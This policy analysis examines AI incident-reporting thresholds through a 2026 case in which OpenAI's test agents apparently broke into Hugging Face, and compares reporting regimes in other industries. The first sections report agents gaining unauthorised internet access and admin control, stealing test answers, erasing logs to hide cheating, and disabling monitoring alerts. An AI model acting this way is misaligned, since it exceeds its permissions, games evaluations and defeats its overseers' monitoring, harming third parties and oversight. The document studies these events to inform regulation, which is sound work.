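SB 53 probably did not require a report of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack is the best-documented test of the reporting thresholds so far. OpenAI has published a detailed account of it, and California has sued over it. A study of ten other incidents found further gaps in the thresholds, especially for harms that build up slowly across many people.

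### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the following dates.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the breach affected its own data |
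| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity linked to the test |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence connecting its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking about the attack as a possible victim and did not know that its own agents were responsible. The agents had run code in 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

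OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before then:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

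On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI could evidently warn an outsider about a danger within a day, at least when the outsider was a supplier who could fix it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

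### The attack under SB 53

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require harm that did not occur in the attack.

Nobody was hurt, so the attack would not qualify as **interference with the weights** even if the agents had copied a model's weights.

**Catastrophic harm** is a closer match, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody has suggested that Hugging Face's losses came close to the law's $1 billion threshold.

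The event fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", since the agents spent days attacking another company before OpenAI noticed. But a loss of control counts under SB 53 only if somebody is hurt.

**Deception of the developer** does not require harm, but it has three conditions, and the attack might meet only some of them.

This threshold requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought that submitting stolen answers might count as deception, but that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI's August report makes deception more plausible, because its researchers found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs so that the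 evaluator would not notice they had cheated. Hiding stolen answers from an evaluator is different from hiding a break-in, but either could undermine the developer's monitoring.

The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke the models into deceiving the company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

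Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills make an AI agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a break-in with limited losses does far less harm than a mass-casualty event.

A regulator could respond by citing OpenAI's assessment, in which the company called the agents' capabilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and warned that criminals would adopt similar methods. OpenAI could reply that the models behave much better in its products. In tests after the incident, it found that the controls it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But safer products would not settle the matter, because SB 53 also covers models a developer uses internally.

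The law requires a report only when all three conditions are met, so moderate doubt about each can make a report seem unnecessary. Suppose a company's lawyers estimate a 60% chance that the agents' conduct was deceptive, an 80% chance that it fell outside the testing exclusion and a 30% chance that it demonstrated enough catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the attack was reportable is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 14%.

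The state concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold. This is hard to dispute for the three harm-based categories, but OpenAI's later evidence makes it more debatable for the deception category.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September he was saying Governor Newsom had been wrong to choose it over Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, Pho reported. Newsom's executive order that month revived parts of the earlier bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

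### What a deadline would have changed

If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had become aware of it on 19 July, a 72-hour deadline, like the one New York and Illinois will use from 2027, would have ended on 22 July. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches in the EU's Code of Practice would have ended on 24 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, so it could have met all three deadlines by sending regulators a report that day.

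The result changes if awareness is dated from one of the earlier warnings.

| Clock starts | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: unauthorised internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: alert traced to the test | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: internal system compromised | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: alert that led to the discovery | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
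| 20 July: link to Hugging Face found | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period had started on 5 July, a 72-hour or five-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report before the break-in, while a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until a week after the break-in ended.

However, the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened on 5 July, so the earlier dates make sense only if the law also requires reports of earlier events, such as agents reaching the internet without permission. The choice of trigger therefore matters more here than the length of the deadline. Shortening California's deadline to 72 hours would not have produced a report in May or June, because nothing reportable had happened. If unauthorised internet access had been reportable, even a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 10 June, a month before the attack.

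The exercise also shows why a law should specify whose knowledge counts. On 27 June, the staff on call knew that test agents were behaving suspiciously, but the leaders who might have stopped the tests did not understand the full problem. If the reporting period starts only when senior managers understand an event, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

An early report might not have prevented the attack. California's emergency services office would have received a short description of a technical problem inside a private company, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop a test. The report might have helped more inside OpenAI, because someone senior would have had to decide whether the warnings were serious enough to report.

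### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight.

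Bonta is relying on two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither Xinhua nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53.

The suit concerns disclosure in a broad sense. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models under strict control. On this theory, OpenAI was at fault for creating a false impression of safety, which it could have avoided by saying less. A reporting duty would require the company to tell the state about an incident even if it had never promised anything.

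Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI told them that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, at least 54 incidents, or two-thirds of the total, were not public. Some may have been trivial, since an agent that briefly ignores a restriction and an agent that attacks another company could both count as a loss of control.

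These numbers help show whether broader reporting would overwhelm regulators. If an official needed two hours to review each report, 80 reports would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work. Other developers would file reports too, and better monitoring would uncover more incidents, but the total would still be far below the thousands of reports a month in the earlier illustration.

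California has struggled to get the same information through an investigation. Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Fifteen states have also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Even if SB 53 had applied, California would not have received everything it wanted, because the reports the law requires are so brief.

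OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports on the attack as evidence of the company's openness. He has a fair point about incentives, because OpenAI's detailed account gave Bonta dates and admissions that a more secretive company would not have published. Compulsory reporting would at least put a secretive company in the same position.

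Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 54 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $270,000, though it might count them differently. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a single missed report. The court orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties Bonta is seeking.

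The complaint also cites an incident that might fit SB 53's deception category better than the attack does. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the testing exclusion would not apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the deception showed enough catastrophic risk to qualify.

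### Ten incidents and eight criteria

The Hugging Face attack had a clear beginning, an identifiable victim and a developer that eventually explained it. Many harms from AI have none of these. Gomez and colleagues tried their framework for international escalation on ten incidents chosen to cover different kinds of risk. The framework asks about eight things in order:

1. whether AI helped to cause the incident
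2. whether the law excludes that kind of incident, as it may for military uses
3. whether it involved help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of control, any of which justifies immediate escalation
4. whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case they should be assessed together
5. what kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")
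6. whether containing it requires countries to work together
7. whether permanent damage in one country affects others
8. whether a near miss revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere

An incident can end in escalation or in a milder alert, and the framework discards the rest.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalated (5) | Cyber-espionage with Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
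| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discarded (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's failure to report the Tumbler Ridge killer to the police |

The discarded cases show how much depends on the facts available at the time. Gomez and colleagues discarded Tumbler Ridge because they saw ChatGPT as a possible way to detect the danger, not as one of its causes. If ChatGPT encouraged the killer, as *Mother Jones* later reported, the answer to their first question might change. The ricin case is more troubling because it shows that requiring proof of AI's role can delay a warning as much as requiring proof of harm. The rule for immediate escalation exists to catch weapons risks early, but the case did not trigger it because nobody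 had confirmed that AI was involved.

Gomez and colleagues assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack is a test case they did not choose. It would probably trigger immediate escalation as a loss of control. But the case of the coding agent that targeted a maintainer received only an alert, even though they had chosen it to represent loss of control. Reviewers could easily disagree about where loss of control begins.

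Gomez and colleagues picked the ten incidents, wrote the criteria and made the judgements themselves, so the five escalations do not measure how often the framework works. Without an independent list of incidents that deserved escalation, they could not calculate how many the framework missed or escalated unnecessarily. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results and recommend testing the framework with a wider group.

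Two of the five escalations also seem to conflict with the framework's own rules. An incident that does not trigger immediate escalation must reach level 4 to be escalated. Gomez and colleagues say that the deepfakes and the psychological harm reached only level 3 in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions. They still escalated both because they considered the combined harm severe. That may be the right judgement, but a regulator following the written rules would have escalated only three of the five incidents.

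### Four faults in the reporting rules

Gomez and colleagues use this exercise to identify four faults in the EU AI Act and SB 53. They drew these conclusions from analyzing the texts and did not test all ten incidents against either law, so the faults are not failure rates.

The most familiar fault in the current thresholds is requiring confirmed harm before an incident must be reported, even when the danger calls for earlier action, as with the theft of a model's weights. Gomez and colleagues slightly misstate SB 53 here. They cite the broader definition in its whistleblower provisions, which also counts property damage. They also shorten the deception category to "deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert controls", omitting its exclusion for testing and its requirement of increased catastrophic risk. Both errors make the reporting duty look broader than it is, so correcting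 them strengthens the paper's criticism.

A second fault is assessing each incident separately. At the peak of the deepfake episode, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, some of them of children. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might rate only level 2 or 3, while millions of them together might rate level 4 or 5. A company that assessed the images one at a time could conclude that none of them required a report.

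Legal definitions can be impossible to apply to the data a company has. To report breaches of fundamental rights under the EU AI Act, a developer would have to identify all the laws that protect those rights, work out what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its records. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much easier to understand, but they miss moderate harms, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

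They prefer the approach in DORA, the EU law on computer failures in finance, which uses several moderate thresholds, including effects on more than 10% of users, effects in at least two member states and costs above €100,000. A firm can check most of these from its own records. Such thresholds would suit a cyberattack better than a deepfake campaign, where the number of victims matters more than the developer's losses.

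The last fault is treating every harm as an event. Some harms continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". Their main example comes from OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. If a rule treats such a standing condition as a permanent emergency, escalation loses its meaning, but if the rule ignores it, regulators may never examine it.

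How much harm an incident causes may also depend on who is affected, which the severity scales don't account for. A chatbot that agrees with a strange belief may amuse one user but worsen another's psychosis. Gomez and colleagues suggest adjusting severity for vulnerable groups, noting that developers already try to predict users' ages and identify mental-health risks.

### Watching for abnormal changes

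Gomez and colleagues would monitor continuing harms for abnormal changes, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users, whereas a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude counted interactions. The study found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential for a chatbot to undermine a user's judgement, in fewer than one interaction in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. These two figures don't show which company's users are at greater risk. Once developers agreed on categories, they would need to measure them continuously and set tolerances for sudden spikes, sustained increases and high absolute levels.

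A simple version of the rule is to report when

> *r* > *b* + *ks*

where *r* is this week's rate, *b* is the normal rate, *s* is the usual variation from week to week (the standard deviation), and *k* sets how unusual a change must be. Suppose that a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, that 0.070% of them normally show signs of a mental-health crisis, and that *s* is 0.004 percentage points. With *k* set at 3, the company reports when the rate exceeds 0.082%. That is 574,000 people, or 84,000 more than normal.

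The choice of baseline can let a steady increase go unreported. If the rate rose by 0.001 percentage points every week, the company would have to report in week 13 under a fixed baseline. But if the baseline were the average of the previous 12 weeks, it would rise too, and the current rate would never be more than 0.0065 points above it. A report is required only at 0.012. After a year, the number of people showing signs of a crisis each week would have risen from 490,000 to about 854,000 without a report from the company.

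If a product was already harming many people when monitoring began, a stable rate of harm would not trigger a report, even with a fixed baseline. The rule therefore also needs an absolute threshold, which Gomez and colleagues include among the possible triggers.

The rate of psychosis that a company detects among its chatbot's users can rise even if the chatbot is not causing harm. Some people have psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and the company may find more cases because its detection has improved or because more people in distress have started using the product. A regulator could ask the company to run the old and new detection methods side by side, or to compare users of different versions of the model. An abnormal rate therefore gives the regulator good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for a penalty.

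Gomez and colleagues accept that nobody yet has enough data to set reliable baselines across the industry. Developers hold most of the data, and each could set its own baseline in the meantime. A company that set a generous baseline would have fewer changes to report.

### Harm that has happened but does not count

The deepfakes and the psychological harm are a problem for both sides of the debate about when to require reports. People had already been harmed, so a rule that covers actual harm should apply to both. But none of the five incidents that Gomez and colleagues escalated would clearly qualify under SB 53, which does not cover violations of dignity or add up separate injuries. The EU's broader definition might cover the deepfakes as a large-scale breach of fundamental rights, and some of the psychological harm as serious harm to health, if its other conditions were met.

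Requiring reports before harm happens would have helped with the Hugging Face attack, where the warning signs were distinct events that OpenAI's staff had already noticed. It would do little for a continuing harm that no single event reveals. Legislators who want to catch both would need a list of reportable events for cases like the attack and a way of measuring rates for continuing harms.

No known AI incident has clearly reached SB 53's figures for catastrophic harm, so these cases do not show how well a harm threshold works in the disasters it was written for. They also do not show how many other incidents the thresholds have missed. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. Google's models had also broken into other companies' systems, but the public did not learn this until later. Public records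 do not show whether a developer with no known incidents has better controls, weaker monitoring or a greater willingness to keep quiet.

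## Whether compulsory reporting works in other industries

Companies in other industries have had reporting duties for decades, so researchers have measured effects there that nobody can yet measure in AI. The arguments about when AI companies should report depend on whether companies will report, whether regulators can use the reports, and whether harm falls as a result. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, banking, vehicles, aviation, data security and mining. It suggests that companies file most routine reports when the law requires them, but that regulators can easily collect far more than they use. Only a few studies measure harm directly.

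### Do companies report?

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for harmful reactions to medicines and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions also went largely unreported. Among the general practice studies that compared serious reactions with all reactions, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for the more serious ones and 95% overall. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%.

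Reporting rates vary widely in later studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 50 of 132 respondents admitted that they had not always reported suspected reactions. The true share may be higher, because people who answer such a survey are probably more conscientious than those who ignore it.

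These figures mainly describe doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who in many countries report voluntarily, about products made by others. Their closest counterparts in AI are a deployer's staff. The same pattern appears with medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of several thousand health professionals. About 45% had encountered harm or a fault involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from slightly different sets of studies, so they give only a rough idea of how many people didn't report a problem they had encountered.

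Manufacturers do better, at least with the reports they file. American drug companies must forward reports of serious and unexpected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) describes an analysis of 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014, about 90% of which arrived on time. Roughly 12% of the reports of deaths were late, compared with roughly 9% of the rest.

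The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* reports that the researchers accepted that companies may take longer to verify a death, but the rules do not allow extra time for that. The FDA wants the raw information and does not ask the company to decide whether the drug was responsible. The editor of the journal that published the analysis blamed the delays on weak enforcement, saying no company had been disciplined for reporting late.

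Medical device makers had a worse record overall, but not for deaths. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within the 30-day limit and about 13.5% after it. The rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were on time. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could have improved the overall figure considerably by pursuing a few firms.

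Both studies rely on dates that the companies supplied, and neither can count reports that companies never filed. A company can also make a report less alarming. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported.

### A defect that General Motors did not report

The ignition switch in several small General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position while the car was moving. When it did, the engine cut out and the airbags lost power, so they might not inflate in a crash. GM engineers knew about the slipping before the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale in 2004, but the company classed it as a customer convenience issue, not a safety issue.

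GM later admitted that by the spring of 2012 some of its staff knew the ignition switch could disable the airbags. Carmakers must report a known safety defect within five working days, but GM did not notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration until February 2014, about 20 months after those staff knew. In May 2014 it paid a $35 million civil penalty, then the maximum, and in September 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

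GM's delay came partly from the company's early classification of the fault as an inconvenience, which gave engineers no reason to call the regulator. Ignorance of the rule does not explain the delay, because the duty was clear and GM had plenty of lawyers. An AI developer could make the same mistake when an agent gets around a restriction, by treating the behavior as a bug to fix and not as a sign of danger.

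Concealing safety data can be an offence even if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. According to Andrews, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges concerning several drugs, including that it had withheld safety data about the diabetes drug Avandia. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010 because of a suspected risk to the heart. It lifted the restrictions in 2013 after concluding from safety data that the risk was no higher than with other treatments.

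The regulator also failed in GM's case. In 2007 an official at the traffic safety agency proposed investigating airbag failures in the same cars, and the agency decided against it. A prompt report from GM would have explained the failures, but the agency already knew enough to ask for an explanation.

### How higher fines can make reports less useful

Banks must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering to the authorities, and regulators fine banks that don't. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of this arrangement. In the model, raising the fine eventually leaves investigators with less useful information, because banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything.

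Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are money laundering, and its screening correctly classifies 90% of the laundering transactions and 90% of the legitimate ones.

| | Laundering | Legitimate | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 90 | 990 | 1 in 12 |
| Looks normal | 10 | 8,910 | 1 in 892 |
| All transactions | 100 | 9,900 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose also that each report costs the bank $50 in staff time, and that the authorities uncover 10% of the laundering the bank does not report. The bank pays a fine only if it did not report a transaction that the authorities later prosecute. Reporting an innocent customer costs it nothing beyond the $50.

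1. With a fine of $100,000, keeping quiet about a suspicious transaction costs the bank an average of 1/12 × 10% × $100,000, or about $833. Reporting it for $50 is cheaper.
2. Keeping quiet about a normal-looking transaction costs an average of 1/892 × 10% × $100,000, or about $11. The bank saves money by not reporting it.
3. The authorities therefore receive 1,080 reports, and one in 12 concerns real laundering. If they have time to investigate 540 of them, chosen at random, they will find about 45 launderers.
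4. The government now raises the fine to $1 million. Keeping quiet about a normal-looking transaction costs an average of $112, so the bank reports that as well.
5. The authorities receive 10,000 reports, of which one in 100 concerns laundering. The same 540 investigations find about five launderers, no more than if the authorities had picked transactions without any reports.

The bank starts to report everything when the fine exceeds

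> *F* = *c* / (*qI*)

where *c* is the cost of a report, *q* is the probability that a normal-looking transaction is laundering, and *I* is the chance that the authorities uncover laundering the bank did not report. In the example, *F* is $446,000.

A fine can also be too low. If screening costs $1 per transaction, the bank spends $10,000 on screening and $54,000 on reports to avoid an average of nine fines. If each fine is less than about $7,100, the bank would save money by not screening at all. It would then be like an AI developer that chooses not to look for problems.

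Takáts argues that fines for failing to report should fall as the harm from laundering rises. Greater harm gives the government reason to investigate harder, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery in the example doubled to 20%, the fine at which the bank reports everything would halve to $223,000. Takáts also suggests charging banks a small fee for each report. With the chance of discovery still at 10%, a $50 fee would double the cost of reporting and raise that threshold to $892,000.

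The model depends on the assumption that the bank can report a transaction or not, but cannot convey how suspicious the transaction is. If the bank could attach an honest score to each report, investigators could start with the 1,080 suspicious cases even after receiving all 10,000. A legislature can therefore reduce the problem by requiring graded reports, as well as by limiting fines.

Takáts offered American trends as evidence. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. These trends fit the model, but there is no comparison group, and prosecutions could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reports, such as investigators' new priorities after the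 attacks of September 2001.

### Do more reports mean worse ones?

Italy provides a better test because its financial intelligence unit scores the risk of each report it receives from banks. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them. It compares each inspected bank, before and after the visit, with similar uninspected banks.

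An inspection increased the number of reports a bank filed by about 18%. Low-risk and high-risk reports rose by roughly similar amounts, so the researchers found no sign that banks responded mainly by filing more low-risk reports. The increase came mainly from banks where inspectors followed up with action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand.

After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk, although the intelligence unit saw no significant improvement in the mix of reports. The banks may have become more worried about the same sort of transaction, or wanted to look diligent.

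Inspectors did not choose banks at random, which could bias the result, although matching similar banks reduces this problem. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy and the intelligence unit, whose inspections they were assessing. They found that moderate pressure did not lower the quality of the reports, but their result does not rule out that very large fines would.

Another Italian study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), was less reassuring. It examined 2009 to 2012, after Italy began to rely more on banks' own judgement and less on standard criteria. It concluded that false reports had probably increased and missed laundering had decreased, though it inferred the decrease from a theoretical model because undetected laundering cannot be counted. Both studies could be right, since Italian banks may already have been reporting too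 much, and inspections may have increased the volume without changing the mix of reports.

### What investigators do with bank reports

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. The institutions also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which the law requires even when nothing looks suspicious.

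In 2025, 11.7% of criminal tax investigations started with one of these reports, but almost 89% had at least one report connected with the main suspect. Other agencies' figures are lower but still substantial. The FBI linked bank reports to 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Investigators seem to use the reports mainly as an archive to search once they have a suspect.

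Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, regards this as a failure. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that if the data are mainly useful after somebody has noticed a crime, the police could get them with a warrant. The comparison in his title is unfair, because the 275 is his estimate of how many tax investigations began with a suspicious activity report, while the 28.7 million also includes cash reports and other filings. If only suspicious activity reports are counted, the ratio is about one investigation for every 17,500 reports, and that includes investigations by only one of the 464 agencies that can search the main database.

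The ratio is still low, and his objection matters for AI. A regulator that wants early warning needs staff who read reports as they come in. The IRS has such teams for financial crime. It says investigators in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to go through reports and assign leads, and that these teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years (IRS, 2026).

Investigators use the automatic cash reports much less. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), counts about 167 million of them from 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's search portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The reporting threshold has been $10,000 since 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut each year's reports by at least 90%.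 A numerical threshold in an AI law, such as the amount of computing power that brings a developer under it, could become just as outdated, and probably much sooner.

Fast reporting is useful when the recipient can act on it immediately. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud recover their money, received reports of $362.6 million in losses in 2025. Its partners froze half of that money.

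### Protecting pilots who admit mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low air traffic control was allowing them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines.

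The Federal Aviation Administration created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has received the reports since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and issues alerts when it finds a hazard.

Pilots get limited protection in return for information. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report with NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA has collected well over a million reports on these terms.

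The number of reports shows that people will admit to mistakes when doing so protects them, but not how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and traffic control have all improved, and there is no similar country or period without such a system to compare against. It is also impossible to estimate from the reports how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to file.

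Aviation also only partly supports the case for compulsory reports of AI near misses. Operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents, such as fires in flight, but people report their own mistakes to NASA voluntarily. A similar system for AI would require developers to report specified events and let their employees report anything else in confidence. Protection from penalties would have to cover individual engineers, as it does pilots, but not the company.

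### Does harm fall?

American states began to require companies to notify people about breaches of their personal data in 2003, when California's law took effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states before and after they adopted such laws. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

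A notice could reduce theft by letting people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, or by giving companies a reason to improve their security, since sending a notice is embarrassing. The study cannot separate these two effects.

The estimate may be too low for two reasons. Someone who learns of a breach is more likely to notice a theft and complain about it, which would make a law look less effective than it was. Companies that operated nationally also often notified customers in every state, so states without a law benefited too. But the result is fragile, because a 2008 version of the study that covered fewer years found no statistically significant effect. The method also has the same weakness as the therapist study discussed earlier.

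Mining provides stronger evidence. In 2010 Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law changed only where they appeared. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to the law with mines whose owners were not.

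At the mines covered by the rule, injuries fell by 13% relative to the others, and citations for safety violations fell by 11%. Output per worker also fell, by about 0.9%. Mines report their own injuries, and some managers might have stopped reporting minor ones. But inspectors issue the citations, so the fall in citations suggests that safety did improve.

The comparison is imperfect because the disaster that prompted the law may itself have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones, whatever their financial reports contained. An explosion in April 2010 had killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which a listed company owned. Even so, the result is striking because investors learned nothing they could not have looked up before. Christensen and his co-authors think greater awareness of the records is the likely explanation. A confidential report to a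 state office would not put the same pressure on a company.

The mine rule specified exactly what owners had to disclose. The duty on AI companies that file with the SEC is looser. They must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

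Language models did most of the classification for that study, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample. The low reporting rate is unsurprising, because most incidents have little effect on a large company's profits. The rate still suggests that a general duty to disclose what matters will produce few incident reports if the company decides what matters and to whom.

### What might carry over to AI

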